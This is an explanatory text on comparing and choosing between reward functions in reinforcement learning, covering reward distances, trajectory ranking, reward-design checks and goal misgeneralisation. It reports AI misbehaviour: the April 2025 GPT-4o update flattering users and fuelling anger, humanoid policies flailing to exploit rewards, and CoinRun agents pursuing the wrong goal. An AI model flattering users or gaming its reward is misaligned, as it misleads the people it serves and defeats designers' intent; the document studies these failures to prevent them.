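Gleave and colleagues proved that if a policy is best under one reward, its regret under the other is at most the EPIC distance between the two rewards times $16K\|R\|_2/(1-\gamma)$. Here $\|R\|_2$ is the size of the other reward, and $K$ grows when transitions that the policies make are underrepresented in the sample. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier is $1{,}600K$ times the size of the reward. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it will rarely give a designer a useful number.

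In their main experiment, a simulated point had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned rewards for this task with four methods, measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true one, and trained new policies on each. Rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 led to average returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. Rewards at 0.57 and 0.78 led to −27 and −31. The same split appeared in a second maze with the wall in a different place. But the test was easy because the four rewards fell into two widely separated groups, and in the second maze the reward at 0.069 did better than the one at 0.036. So the experiment shows that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad ones, but it gives little evidence about whether EPIC can rank two good ones.

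### DARD and STARC

To remove shaping, the formula pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for steps that could never happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. This is fine for a hand-written reward that has sensible values everywhere, but a learned reward was not trained on such steps, so its values for them may be meaningless.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). DARD keeps EPIC's two steps but draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves, so nearly all the transitions could really occur. In the main experiment, Wulfe and colleagues learned rewards for two simulated tasks and compared the distances with the performance of policies trained on those rewards.

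In a task that involved steering through bouncing balls, a reward learned by regression led to policies at least as good as those trained on the true reward. Yet EPIC put its distance from the true reward at 0.69, about as far as an unrelated reward, while DARD put it at 0.03. In a task that involved reaching with a robot arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182), although their policies scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 did not reflect how large the gap in performance was. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD in tasks where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. The point maze from the EPIC experiment is one such task.

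Neither distance comes with a guarantee in the other direction, that a large distance means a large potential loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, supplied one. They started from a theorem that in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution. A STARC distance removes all three. One way to do so is to fix any policy $\pi$, calculate its expected return $V^\pi$ from each state, and replace the reward with

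$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $S'$ is now a state that the action can actually lead to. The next steps are to divide the result by its overall size and measure how far apart the two rewards are. For the two-room robot and a policy that chooses rooms at random, this formula gives the same numbers as EPIC, because every room is reachable from every other.

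The guarantee concerns what happens when someone improves a policy by the wrong reward. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under the two rewards, and suppose training moves from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good by $J_2$. Then the loss by the other reward satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. There is also a smaller constant $L$ such that some pair of policies always loses at least $L$ times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. EPIC has no such bound relative to the range of possible returns.

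For their main experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance of the same mathematical form. This is a clear improvement, but the exact calculation is easiest in small random environments. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that in larger environments $V^\pi$ has to be calculated iteratively, which can take about as much computation as learning a policy, the step these distances were meant to avoid.

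### What a distance cannot settle

The distance between the kitchen reward and the entry reward is 0.53 in both directions, so it doesn't show which is better. Most of the experiments above measured the distance to a known true reward, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends distances for that case. A designer with two tied candidates has no true reward, so the distance can only show whether there is a choice to make. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when many learned rewards form clusters, the larger cluster is more likely to be right. That is reasonable if the rewards come from different methods and data, but ten rewards fitted to the same flawed data will also cluster.

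The measured distance also depends on which transitions are in the sample. In the coin room, the coin and corner rewards agree on every move, so their distance is zero unless the sample includes rooms with the coin somewhere else. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because neither policy went there much. The distance was 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on this reward did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward.

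Nyanhongo and colleagues show that EPIC also becomes unreliable when the sample is missing most of the transitions in its averages, and they propose extra terms that make it less sensitive to the gaps. In a ten-by-ten grid, for example, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the 10,000 possible pairings of start and end squares.

Estimated distances can also make equivalent rewards look different. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance was zero. Their estimate for the negated reward was 1.71. A sensible precaution is to add random shaping to one candidate and measure its distance from the original. If the two candidates are no further apart than the original and its shaped copy, the measurement is not evidence that they differ.

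### When equivalence depends on the environment

Positive rescaling is safe under any dynamics, and so is a potential-based term that depends on the state the agent actually reaches, but S′-redistribution is not. If a new environment makes state X certain in the earlier example, one reward gives 10 and its former equivalent gives 5. The identifiability paper by Skalse and colleagues contains a much stronger result. For any choice of average rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward that was equivalent to the true one in the old environment has exactly those averages in the new one. Learning a reward up to S′-redistribution therefore guarantees nothing about those actions in the new environment.

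EPIC is stricter because two rewards can have the same best policy under one set of dynamics and different ones under another. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for crossing a small grid next to a cliff. When moves always worked, both rewards had the same best policy. When the agent could slip, the best policy for one reward took a detour away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.27. A designer who expects the dynamics to change can use EPIC if the rewards have meaningful values for unusual transitions, or can recalculate DARD or STARC with the new dynamics.

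The same problem can arise by accident when people judge behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider a task in which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2, but most people would prefer the first, presumably because they judge how good the decisions were. A model fitted to such judgements does not learn the reward. It learns the *optimal advantage*

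$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best possible return from a state and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best possible return after taking action $a$ there. The advantage is 0 for a best action and negative for any other.

The optimal advantage works surprisingly well as a reward. Knox and colleagues show that it is the true reward shaped with $V^*$ as the potential, so it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. It is also easy to learn from, since each action's reward already shows whether the action was optimal.

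But the advantage has the training environment built into it. For the two-room robot under the kitchen reward, $V^*$ is 8 in both rooms, so the advantage is 0 for pressing the kitchen button and −4 for pressing the hall button. Suppose an electrician swaps the buttons' wires. The kitchen reward still rewards being in the kitchen, so a robot retrained on it learns to press the other button. A robot retrained on the advantage keeps pressing the kitchen button, stays in the hall, and gets a return of 0 out of a possible 8.

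Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen with rewards learned from demonstrations. In random environments with 16 states, a learned reward that could depend on the action turned into a shaped advantage. After the dynamics changed, a policy trained on it did only slightly better than random. A learned reward that could depend only on the state matched the true reward. But this restriction does not guarantee a good reward, since the two rewards that did badly in the EPIC experiment both came from this method, one with the restriction and one without.

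Learned advantages can also fail in tasks that end. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how well it fits comparisons between clips of equal length. In an endless discounted task, this is harmless because it is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential. In a task that can end, a positive constant encourages the agent to keep going, and a negative one encourages it to stop. Knox and colleagues reduced but did not remove this bias by including clips that continue after the end of the task, with zero reward for the extra steps. They used small grids and simulated judgements that followed their own theory, so the results show what happens if people judge decisions rather than outcomes, but not how often they do so.

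### Choosing between equivalent rewards

If two candidates are equivalent in every environment where the designer will use them, the only remaining reason to prefer one is how quickly and reliably a policy learns from it, which can differ substantially. In 100 small grids, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why shaping can help without changing the goal. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The choice of potential can therefore speed up or slow down learning, but enough training will overcome a bad one.

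If the candidates are equivalent only in the training environment, the designer should treat them as different rewards and keep both under consideration.

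## Inspecting behaviour and ranking trajectories

Two reward functions that really differ can lead to policies with the same task score, because the score doesn't capture everything the policies do. Designers can watch the policies to look for these other differences in behaviour. They can also calculate how much reward each function gives to trajectories already known to be good or bad, which requires no training.

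### Which episodes to watch

Randomly chosen episodes show what a policy usually does but often miss rare faults. If 30 random episodes contain no fault, the true fault rate could still be almost 10%, since a policy with that rate would show none in 30 episodes about one time in 20.

It therefore helps to add the episodes in which each policy got the highest return under its own reward. If that reward encourages unwanted behaviour, these episodes probably contain a lot of it. The designer should also watch episodes that rank high under one reward and low under the other, which can be found by pooling the episodes from both policies and calculating each episode's return under both rewards.

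*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) describes an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that finds the points where two policies choose different actions. It runs one policy and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When the actions differ, it runs the second policy for a few steps (five in a video game, ten in a highway simulation), then returns the simulator to the point where they differed and continues with the first. Afterwards the policies swap roles, because the policy being run determines which situations come up. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in a similar way and also records the state that each policy ends up in.

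This usually produces far too many disagreements to watch, and many are trivial. One car may overtake on the left and another on the right, for example, and both are soon back in the same lane. Amitai and Amir therefore rank each disagreement by how different the final states are:

$$\text{importance} = \left|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\right|, \qquad V(s) = V_1(s) + V_2(s)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states that the two policies reach, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the policies' estimates of a state's value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. People then watch the top five disagreements with both policies on screen. In a user study, people identified the better of two agents more often with this method than with separate highlights of each agent. In a second study, which asked people to describe how agents differ, the two methods did about equally well.

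The formula can miss important disagreements when the two policies come from different rewards. Suppose the coin is no longer in the corner, so the coin policy ends at the coin and the corner policy ends in the corner. If each policy values its own destination at 1 and the other's at 0, both states have a total value of 1. The importance is then zero, although the designer needs to see this disagreement. Taking the absolute gap for each policy before adding them, $|V_1(s_1) - V_1(s_2)| + |V_2(s_1) - V_2(s_2)|$, gives 2 and puts the clip at the top of the list.

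### A protocol for rating them

People who know which reward produced a clip may see what they expect to see. A rating study in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is a good model for avoiding this, and most of the following steps come from it:

1. Mix the clips from all candidates in random order and hide which reward produced each one.
2. Have at least two people rate each clip, with the task description in front of them.
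3. Ask separately whether the policy completed the task and whether it did so in a natural way.
4. Ask how confident the raters are, and let them mark a clip as impossible to judge.
5. Show some clips twice without saying so.
6. Record quantities that a camera cannot show, such as force.

The separate questions matter because a policy can complete a task in an unnatural way, which a single overall rating could hide. In the study, raters scored 75 clips high for completion but scored 11 of those low for naturalness.

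When raters scored a clip a second time, they gave the same completion score in 84% of cases and the same naturalness score in 62%. The two raters also agreed with each other more on completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.54 for naturalness. Each figure comes from only 16 to 24 pairs of ratings, but together they suggest that a designer who wants to use naturalness to break a tie between reward functions needs more than two raters.

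### What two raters could and could not see

The rating study was part of a larger project, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD). Earlier papers had tested automated reward-writing methods with different models, tasks and amounts of training. BIRD compared six of these methods using the same language model to write the rewards. All but one had a budget of 40 trained policies per search. A method called REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but otherwise no method consistently beat another. BIRD also tested 30 individual design choices, such as how much feedback to give the language model, and only four clearly raised scores.

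A combination of a few simple choices then beat all six methods, but a higher score did not mean that the policies behaved as intended. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips from the four groups of tasks. This table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
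| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies move or balance) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (a robot cares for a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last two correlations are both low, but for different reasons. On the care tasks, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often could not see whether the tool was touching the right place. Video also doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. The care robot that pressed with more than 3,000 newtons scored well on the benchmark's standard reward but poorly on a separate reward meant to capture patients' preferences. A designer comparing two such policies should therefore plot the contact force for both, even if the videos look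 good.

On the humanoid tasks, people rated the policies lower than the benchmark did, and the benchmark seems to be at fault. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but all nine flailed instead of walking or crawling as a person would, and raters judged them unnatural. The benchmark's reward therefore cannot be used to choose a policy that walks properly. This does not mean that high scores made the policies worse, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks were the lowest possible.

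A model that can interpret images may be less accurate than human raters on good policies, which are usually the ones that tie. In BIRD, such a model was about as accurate as people on policies with low benchmark scores. On high-scoring policies, its ratings were off by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people, though the uncertainty is large. The model had also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only when people looked at the clips.

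The strange walking could have been a quirk of the training algorithm. To find out, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the problem was in the reward. Designers can run this test before they train anything.

### How many crashes a reward will tolerate

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example with a self-driving car. Under some reward, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. The order looks right. But consider a policy that crashes on one drive in ten:

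$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

This is better than 0, so training would favour driving with that policy over staying parked. If $q$ is the share of drives that end in a crash, driving has the higher expected return as long as

$$10(1-q) - 50q > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Few people would get into a car that crashes on one drive in seven, but this reward favours sending it out.

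The calculation can distinguish between rewards that perform equally well in training. Suppose a rival reward gives −1,000 for a crash and is otherwise the same. If neither trained policy crashes during testing, the two get the same task score and the same return. But under the rival reward, driving is better than staying parked only if fewer than 1 drive in 101 ends in a crash. This difference matters on icy roads, where any policy crashes more often and staying parked may be the better choice.

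*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies this check to published rewards. It starts with a simpler comparison between a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which the researchers could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. The researchers then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns under each reward, and compared it with accident statistics. All nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked even with a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. Road safety is the wrong standard for one of the nine, which was for a racing game.

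To express the threshold as a distance, the researchers count a crash as half a drive. In the example with returns of 10, 0 and −50, the break-even point is five safe drives per crash, or a distance of 5.5 drives. If a drive is 10 km, that is one crash every 55 km.

Stricter rewards can be hard to train with. If the designer accepts at most one crash in 100,000 drives, the penalty has to be about 1,000,000. An untrained agent crashes all the time, so with that penalty it may learn never to move. The paper suggests starting with a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The proper value should not depend on how well the agent currently drives.

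### Other checks that need no training

The crash-rate check is one of eight in the same paper, which reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, but failing any of the last four is only a warning sign.

| What to look for | How to check | Finding or example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Look for rewards for how to act, not for outcomes, with no guarantee that they are harmless | At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, for example to discourage changing lanes |
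| Wrong order | Compare two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way | Seven of nine rewards put a crash above staying parked |
| Wrong attitude to risk | Calculate the break-even failure rate | All nine tolerated far too many crashes |
| Loopholes | Edit a bad trajectory just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, and compare returns | One car stuck to the middle of a race track when a better line was available |
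| Missing outcomes | List everything that matters and look for anything the reward ignores | A reward without passenger comfort permits violent braking |
| Double counting | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repair costs both count damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Ask how the designers chose the reward | All eight groups that described their process had tuned by hand |
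| Incomplete description | Look for the reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode | Only one of ten publications gave them all |

The designer can run the first four checks on both tied candidates. If only one passes, that is a strong reason to choose it. If both fail, the designer can fix both before choosing between them.

The loophole check is especially useful after an inspection. Suppose a rater notices that a delivery robot circles a parcel before picking it up. The designer can cut the circles out of the recorded trajectory and recalculate the return. If the return goes down, the reward function favours circling, and more training will not remove the behaviour.

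### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison of trajectories into a score. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and the designer ranks the same set by their returns under a candidate reward. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

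Five trajectories that a person has ranked from best to worst form ten pairs. If there are no ties, a reward that orders nine pairs correctly scores $(9-1)/10 = 0.8$, and one that orders seven correctly scores $(7-3)/10 = 0.4$. A reward that orders eight pairs correctly and gives equal returns within each of the other two pairs scores $8/\sqrt{10 \times 8}$, or about 0.89.

The score treats all ranking errors as equally serious. In the driving example, a person would rank the options from best to worst as follows: safe drive, parked, one-in-ten chance of a crash, certain crash. The reward swaps the middle two and gets the other five pairs right, so it scores 0.67. A reward that made a harmless mistake about two equally safe drives could get the same score. Designers should therefore look at which pairs a reward gets wrong as well as its score.

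The trajectories also have to start from the same state, or at least the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, potential-based shaping can change the order of their returns, so two equivalent rewards can get different scores. The set should include clearly different kinds of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues collected their trajectories from agents at different stages of training.

They tested how many trajectories are enough by scoring 54 rewards for the food-and-water task, first with 1,200 trajectories and then with smaller samples. The ranking of the rewards had an average correlation of 0.83 with the full-set ranking when they used 12 trajectories, and 0.93 when they used 25. At 0.83, about 9% of pairs of rewards were in the wrong order. Those were presumably pairs with similar scores, so 12 trajectories may be enough to reject a bad reward but not to choose between two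 good ones.

When two candidates tie, people's time is better spent judging only the pairs of trajectories that the candidates rank differently, because a judgement on a pair they rank the same way can't favour either candidate. The designer can find these pairs by calculating both sets of returns first. If there are eight such pairs and the raters side with reward A on six, the evidence is weak, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. If they side with A on all eight, the figure is below 1%. The pairs should come from enough different trajectories that one odd clip doesn't decide most of the judgements.

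### Two small user studies

In the first study, from 2025, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task, each under three conditions. When people saw only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories, they picked the reward that led to the better policy 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient for each reward, and to 95% with the addition of a plot of the rankings.

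Eleven people were enough to detect such a large difference because each person could be compared with themselves. But this was an easy test of the coefficient. The researchers used the task score both to rank the trajectories and to decide which reward was better, so the "expert" ranking was never wrong. The rewards in most pairs also differed widely. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward averaged fewer than two hunger-free steps per episode, compared with about 30 or more for the better one. The study shows that the coefficient helps people avoid a bad reward, which is easier than choosing between two that perform equally well.

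The second study used a harder task and a real person's judgements. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked people to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips, an expert's preference for each pair, and each clip's return under their current weights. Six of the eleven participants also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

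The averages hide how few people are behind the difference:

| Group | Landing success for each participant's reward |
|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 99% |
| With the coefficient | 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100%, 100% |

The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042) in a one-sided test, which looked only for an improvement. It would not have been significant if one more person without the coefficient had done as well as the participant who reached 99%. The result is encouraging, but the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large.

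The individual coefficients are more useful to someone choosing between candidates. None of the three rewards with coefficients below 0.45 produced a successful landing. The eight with coefficients above 0.6 had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. One with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing, while another with a coefficient of 0.62 produced one every time. A low coefficient is therefore a good reason to reject a reward, but a small difference between high coefficients is little reason to prefer one reward over another.

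This may be partly because a reward can rank trajectories well and still be hard to learn from. One participant's reward gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It scored 0.73, but agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time, perhaps because they rarely discovered the reward by landing there by accident.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Inspecting a language model means reading its responses and talking to it. The best-known case in which such an inspection conflicted with the metrics is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28 because it was *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were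 using ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

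Before the release, the new model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI wrote that no tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy.

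In a less forgiving account, The Decoder reported that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management wanted the higher engagement seen in the A/B tests. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, testers had misgivings and the company released the model because of the data from users. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

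The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had just added the same kind of feedback to the reward. A model trained to get more approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. The testers' impressions were vaguer but came from a different source, so they could reveal a fault that the reward and the A/B tests shared.

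A more structured inspection might have made the warning harder to dismiss. Raters could have compared the old and new models' responses to the same prompts without knowing which was which, and scored flattery separately from helpfulness. Some prompts would have needed to come from users with bad plans or false beliefs, since a sycophantic model and an honest one may give similar answers to a factual question.

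OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B tests look good. Designers choosing between rewards can make a similar commitment by deciding, before anyone watches a clip, which observations would rule a candidate out. Otherwise, they can easily explain away an uncomfortable impression when all the numbers are good.

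## Finding environments where the candidates disagree

Watching policies helps only if the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour in an environment the designer observes. The coin reward and the corner reward lead to the same behaviour while the coin stays in the far corner, so the designer has to change the room.

### Separating features that occur together

Ties like this arise when two features of the training environment always appear together and each reward depends on a different one. The designer can start by listing everything that is true whenever a policy succeeds. In the coin room, a successful agent is touching the coin, standing in the far corner, next to two walls and at least eight moves into the episode. The designer can then separate these features one at a time. For example, a coin halfway along the far wall is still next to a wall but no longer in a corner. If the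 designer changes everything at once, they can't tell which feature is responsible for a failure.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour more than the shape.

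But the training doesn't show whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines. A test can choose between two rewards only if the designer knows which behaviour is right. For instance, a room with no coin separates the corner reward from the coin reward, but it doesn't help the designer choose if they don't care where the agent goes in such a room.

Among the tests that meet this condition, the best are those in which the candidates disagree most. Regret gives a simple measure. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for rewards A and B in environment $M$:

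$$d(M) = \text{regret}_A(\pi_B) + \text{regret}_B(\pi_A)$$

Each regret is a share of the range between the worst and best possible returns under that reward, so the scales of the two rewards don't affect the score. A score of 0 means each policy is also best under the other reward, which makes the environment useless as a test. A score of 2 means each policy is as bad as possible under the other reward.

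*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates a similar search when there are many candidates. Its program keeps a set of rewards that fit what the designer has specified so far, and proposes the environment that should narrow this set the most. The designer writes a reward that works there, the program updates the set, and the process repeats. The paper tests this method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones, using a reward with six weighted terms.

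With simulated designers, the roads the program proposed improved the reward faster than random roads or the roads with the closest obstacles. The remaining candidates may all lead to the same manoeuvre on a crowded road, even though it is hard to drive on. One road the program proposed had only two other cars, and the current reward led to a crash there.

He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own university. The rewards that resulted from the program's proposals caused the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Some of the trajectories that the experts rated worst violated none of the criteria, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. Checking for a list of forbidden events therefore can't replace comparing the behaviour that each candidate rewards.

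The search takes a lot of computation because the program has to find the best trajectory for every candidate reward in every environment it considers. Having only two candidates reduces the work, but 200 environments still require 400 such calculations, which is too many if each one means training a large neural network.

### The coin room with a moving coin

Suppose the designer places the coin at random in one of the 24 squares other than the start. A policy that seeks the coin fetches it every time. A policy that takes a shortest route to the corner enters eight of those squares, so it touches the coin by accident in $8/24$, or one third, of the rooms, and a success rate of 33% should be expected from a policy that ignores the coin entirely.

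A coin in a side corner makes a better test than one in the centre. The centre lies on 36 of the 70 shortest routes to the far corner, so a corner-seeker has about an even chance of touching a coin there. Each of the two side corners lies on only one route. The policy might still take that route if it happens to follow the wall, so the designer should try both side corners, since no shortest route passes through both.

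Including a few such rooms in training may not reveal the difference. If 1% of training episodes have a randomly placed coin, the corner-seeker's success rate is

$$0.99 \times 100\% + 0.01 \times 33.3\% \approx 99.33\%$$

The coin-seeker scores 100%, so the two differ by less than 0.7 percentage points. In a sample of 100 training episodes, the corner-seeker would have no failures about half the time, so for practical purposes the two are tied in training. But if the designer tests only in rooms with a random coin, the corner-seeker has a 0.4% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The designer should therefore keep the score for unusual rooms separate from the overall average.

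*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) calls the exact version of this tie *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment has it between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies under every distribution available in training. The original coin room is ambiguous, but moving 1% of the coins removes the ambiguity, because a policy that goes to the corner is then slightly worse than the best policy. So an environment can be unambiguous by this definition and still leave a tie that no realistic number of training runs would break.

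Friedl and colleagues also prove that if a training method can return any policy that is best in an ambiguous environment, it can return one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. They prove only that this is possible, and which objective a learner will actually favour depends on its inductive bias.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to find a usable test. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, and an engineer's labels provide the reward. It could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two goals differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, but on those the engineer doesn't know which answer is right. A designer could partly get around this by planting subtle bugs in code known to work.

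### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This became a standard example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy behaves well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

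Running to the end of a level involves both moving right and reaching the wall. To separate the two, the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the part of the system that estimates how good each state is gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall. A designer who relied on those estimates would have misjudged what the policy was pursuing.

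As in the coin room, accidental success can be misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, which could be mistaken for partial success. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the researchers thought the difference might come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

A little variety in training was enough to fix the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues needed more variety in a maze, where a mouse trained to find cheese near the top-right corner kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.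 So there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

### Training on the environments with the highest regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed why a small share of unusual levels may not be enough. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the proxy goal from the true one. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If training can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this one. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of the deployment levels distinguish the goals, and that pursuing the proxy can reduce the return by more than $C$ in each. The policy's average return in deployment can then be more than $\beta C$ below the best.

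Their alternative is to train on the levels in which the policy currently has the most regret. In the ideal case, this leads to the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \; \text{regret}(\pi;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is a level. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle be best in all of them, so the lowest possible value is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture of those levels it meets later.

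The coin room shows how different the two standards are. If a corner-seeker always moves right first and 1% of coins are moved in training, its average return is less than 0.01 below the best. But when the coin is one square up from the start, the best return is 1 and the corner-seeker gets 0, which is the largest possible regret. A search for the room with the highest regret would pick this one.

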